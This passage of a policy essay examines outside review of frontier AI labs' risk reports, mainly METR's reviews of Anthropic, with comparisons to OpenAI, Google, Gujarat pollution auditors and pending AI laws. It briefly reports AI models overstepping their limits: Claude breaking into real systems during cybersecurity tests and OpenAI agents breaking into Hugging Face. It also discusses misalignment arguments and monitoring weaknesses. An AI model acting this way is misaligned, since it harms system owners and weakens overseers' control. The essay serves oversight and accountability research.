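6. **The next day**, the chief executive decides. She may overrule the forecast, but first has to put her reasons in the same file and send it to the board.
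7. **Six months later**, two people spend a week retesting the model, whether or not Larkfield released it, and the administrator scores the forecasts.

Suppose the model scores 57, which is below the alarm, but the median forecast for the second question is 14 percent. Larkfield gives the model only to vetted researchers while it builds the safeguards. The model then scores 71 on the retest. A forecast of 14 percent meant that the danger probably would not come, so the forecast's penalty is only 0.02, though the sales department may complain that the danger never came.

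The protocol delays the launch by only three working days, because its first three steps happen before testing would have started anyway. It uses about 25 days of staff time, including three for the administrator and one for the chief executive. The retest takes ten of those 25 days. Without it, Larkfield would never learn whether its forecasters were too cautious, but a busy company would be tempted to cut it first, especially for a model that earns nothing.

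## Can outside reviewers keep the forecasts honest?

Larkfield would find it harder to cancel its six-month retest if someone outside the company were waiting for the result. External review, in which outsiders assess a company's risk argument, can create that pressure. Anthropic has published more external review than its rivals, most of it by METR. Until recently, though, METR could review a model early or with good access to the evidence, but rarely both.

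### When Anthropic has to ask for a review

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must commission an external review when it concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public Risk Report leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. The second condition is fairly strict, because any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can declare that it applies.

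The first condition is circular because it depends on Anthropic's own judgment. A review would be most useful when Anthropic has wrongly ruled out that a model crosses the threshold, but the policy doesn't then require one unless the Trust asks for it. The August 2026 report may be an example, since METR, unlike Anthropic, thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold. METR was able to disagree only because Anthropic had voluntarily given it access.

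Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust has to approve them. The reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and they must have reasons to be candid. A team whose income and reputation depend entirely on continued work for AI companies would not qualify. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and their bosses can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their bosses also can't be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at Anthropic, though they can be friends with people there.

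The weakest part of the review process is its timing. Staff draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and make the final decision on any development or release that depends on it, considering any outside comments that have arrived by then. The report next goes to the board and the Trust, and the compulsory reviewers receive it within a week of that. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. A reviewer who finds a serious mistake may therefore point it out 37 days after the board received the report, and even longer after the decision. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at a report, but it doesn't yet require this, and no reviewer can block a model.

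The terms of access are much better. Reviewers get everything except what Anthropic has a legal reason to withhold. They can't reveal confidential details such as a model's size, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also have to assess whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Separately, Anthropic commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. This check does not cover whether its judgments were right.

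### How long a review takes

METR's first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), appeared 159 days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The next was quicker, with METR (2026) publishing its assessment of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on March 12, 29 days after the version it reviewed. Anthropic had meanwhile sent METR a revised version, which METR also reviewed.

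METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February Risk Report took 52 days, according to METR's timetable. Anthropic shared private evidence on March 6, and METR sent back a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft review on April 14 and two finished versions on April 27. A 30-day limit would have run out on April 5, before METR sent its draft.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information and, because the two organizations were still trying out the process, could also veto the review. It did neither. METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

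By the time the review came out, Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about three months and Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. The delay also made METR's verdict milder. METR rated none of its objections "critical", which meant likely to change the report's main conclusion. But it wrote that without the evidence from the months since the release, it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have rated some problems critical if the answers weren't good enough.

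Quick reviews have the opposite problem. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and received a little extra information from the company. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It called the evaluation preliminary, which seems right.

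### What METR found in October

In its August report, Anthropic argues in eight steps that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. It claims, among other things, that the models probably can't do much harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably catch much of what went wrong. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so not an outside reviewer.

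Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the argument on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

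If a reader can't be confident that the models are well aligned or that monitoring would catch misbehavior, the argument depends mostly on what the models are unable to do. The argument's conclusion then won't hold for long, because the next model will be built to be more capable, whereas good monitoring might still work on it. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

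This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could again veto or redact it and again made no redactions. METR changed some wording after hearing from the company, but none of its conclusions.

In its work on automated research, METR found another difference between the public and private versions. The public report stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

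The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of progress, so a reader would react very differently to 1.97 than to 1.3. In both cases the public version was more reassuring than the private one. Two cases are too few to establish a habit, though one would expect a company that edits its own evidence to make it more reassuring.

| METR's review | Timing | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
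|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | About 3 months after the release of Opus 4.6 | Private supplement, internal review, answers to questions | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| Misalignment, August report | 97 days after the date the report describes | The internal report only | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| Automated research, August report | 113 days after the date the report describes | The private report, scores of unreleased models, training data, interviews | Redaction, used heavily in the accompanying assessment |

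A company sometimes finds its own mistakes while preparing for a reviewer. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling records for METR in August noticed a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The company might never have found the fourth incident if it hadn't promised to show METR the files.

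### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic changed its terms for outside reviewers on October 15. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team's six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

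A reviewer who works on site could solve the timing problem by following a model during training and raising objections before anyone has chosen a launch date. During the 11-week assessment that ended in October, Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask for or get access to the unreleased models.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month earlier that embedding METR would achieve little because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. METR also works from a research center that hosts some of those people. Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Anthropic's rules for compulsory reviews do exclude current partners and housemates,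 but in such a small field, reviewers can still have other close ties to the people they review.

The more serious weakness is that the reviewers lack authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. Doing so would do Anthropic some harm, because METR could tell the public and Anthropic now has shareholders who would ask why. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR has since published the 1.97 figure, which a compliant reviewer would not have done.

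Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a consulting firm, and works with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks. Accenture's independence deserves at least as much scrutiny as METR's, because Accenture announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 and helps its clients adopt Claude.

### What OpenAI and Google show outsiders

OpenAI often brings in outsiders before a release, but gives them narrower questions. Its 2025 framework provides for outside testing when OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and good testers are available. For GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI an interim report on August 1, 2025, six days before the launch. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the public version. According to Sato, who works at METR, that version left out some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, some context on the interim report, and details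 of an "assurance checklist" in which OpenAI answered questions about the model and its training. Sato said that METR had made these cuts and that none of them affected the conclusions.

METR (2025) also assessed the risks of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released it that November. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR conducted a brief independent investigation of their behavior. But OpenAI has not published anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports with an outside critique of the whole argument. METR could tell OpenAI what a model seemed able to do, but the company did not disclose most of its reasoning for the launch.

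Google has shown less in public. Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it gave early access to the UK government's AI Security Institute and obtained assessments from several private firms, including Apollo Research. Such early access is well timed, but a company that summarizes its testers' findings can choose what to emphasize.

In early 2026, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic took part in a pilot in which METR assessed the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the same four weeks at each company, from February 16 to March 16. Except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. When companies arrange their own reviews, they can wait for a month when they expect to look good, and a shared schedule prevents this.

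### Auditors whom the polluters don't choose

The best evidence on how to make reviewers independent comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires many of them to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a violation risks losing a customer.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For about half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had engineers repeat a random fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

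Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles such as soot. Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. A clean report was therefore almost worthless. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, the share of factories with clean reports that were over the limit was

(59 − 7) / (100 − 7) ≈ 0.56.

Someone who had never seen a report would have guessed 59 percent. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

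Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from finding better auditors. The researchers changed assignment, pay and rechecking together, so nobody can cleanly separate the three effects. The most likely explanation is that auditors could report honestly without losing their next job, and rechecking made false reports risky.

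Evidence from budget forecasts is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger found in 2013 that euro countries' official forecasts were less biased where an independent institution supplied them. Roel Beetsma and colleagues found in 2019 that European Union countries with independent fiscal councils made more accurate and less optimistic forecasts. But the countries in both studies chose their own arrangements, and governments that already forecast honestly may be more willing to set up a watchdog.

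Chile, whose budget forecasts showed no optimistic bias, gives outside experts an unusually direct role. Panels estimate the economy's long-run growth and the long-run price of copper, a major source of government revenue. For copper, officials drop the highest and lowest estimates and average the rest. The government then uses the panels' figures to work out how much it can spend, so a finance minister who disagrees with the experts can't quietly substitute a more favorable number.

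However, independence doesn't make a forecaster accurate. Britain gave responsibility for its official forecasts to the new Office for Budget Responsibility in 2010. The office expected productivity growth to recover to roughly its old rate, but growth fell short year after year, and the office cut its forecast sharply in 2017.

The most important feature seems to be that the organization under review can't choose the reviewer or affect the reviewer's future. By that standard, METR is better placed than a Gujarat auditor but not fully independent. METR doesn't charge companies for its evaluations, though it acknowledges that they have given it model access and usage credits. But it can't do these evaluations unless companies keep giving it access, so that access could influence METR much as a fee would.

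Rechecking would be easy to copy. A second reviewer could pick two of the eight claims in Anthropic's misalignment argument at random and go through the evidence from scratch. If the first reviewer had been too generous about one claim, the second would examine it 25 percent of the time. If the first had been too generous about three, the chance of examining at least one of them would be

1 − (5/8 × 4/7) ≈ 0.64.

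This comparison is limited because the engineers in Gujarat could take measurements by putting an instrument in a chimney. Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, so an auditor has no standard to check a company's claims against. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence about risk so that a wider group of people can argue about it and develop standards.

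Cotra is right about the overall level of risk. If a second reviewer disagreed with METR about whether a catastrophe was "very unlikely", that would not show that METR was wrong. But reviewers can check many of the facts behind that judgment. METR could establish that one of the sixteen people in Anthropic's survey had never directly given the answer attributed to them, and that an indicator was 1.97. For now, outsiders can judge more reliably whether a company has described its evidence fairly than how dangerous its models are.

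### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice has the firmest requirement in force. Companies that sign its safety chapter must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it can't find anyone suitable after a real search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

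The company still chooses its evaluators under the Code, but the AI Act itself also lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do the work. This is closer to the Gujarat experiment, but the office has to decide to use the power. California's SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors and how far those assessors were involved.

The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, so the companies will choose their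 auditors before those standards are settled.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would not set binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
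- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to third parties through unintended actions. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

Only Schiff's bill would require an outsider's decision before every release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the bank supervision Amodei had in mind, because a company could not revoke the evaluators' access. But government evaluators would also face pressure. A government that wants its companies to beat China's may not welcome a finding that delays them, and governments also produced the biased budget forecasts.

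Anthropic also drafted a federal bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Another critic, Nathan Calvin, objected that the bill would make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better but defended its overall safety record.

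### Secrecy, delay and too few reviewers

Companies have real reasons to keep some evidence secret. Anthropic points out that some of it would help attackers and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. After METR's November assessment, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, defended the heavy redactions by saying that the details could show other companies how to speed up. If so, publishing them could shorten the time everyone has to prepare, which a safety reviewer should also want to avoid.

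That is a good argument for hiding a training method but a poor one for hiding how close a company is to its own threshold, because "roughly two" would not have taught a rival how to get there. Even the sensitive details lose their value as competitors catch up, so Anthropic could promise to release most of them after a year. Until then, as METR put it, readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

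Outside review would cause less delay than the objection suggests. Anthropic has just postponed its next training run by six weeks, which is long enough for a 30-day review. METR needed only 19 days to send its first list of disagreements about the February report. Reviewers can also start before a model is finished, so a company that fears losing a month to its rivals could let them start a month earlier. This would be harder for a company that keeps changing the model until the last week, but its own safety team would have the same trouble.

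The shortage of reviewers is harder to fix. Anthropic describes external review as an experiment because there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for it. METR has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so something METR overlooks could affect assessments across most of the industry. Assigning reviewers at random also makes little difference if there is only one to choose from. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

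The December deadline may make the shortage worse, because six companies will be looking for auditors in the same few weeks. Large consulting firms can supply people quickly, but they often sell other services to the companies they would be checking. The companies could instead pay into a common fund that trains reviewers and assigns them by lot. They could afford it, since Anthropic alone was worth more than a trillion dollars when it went public.
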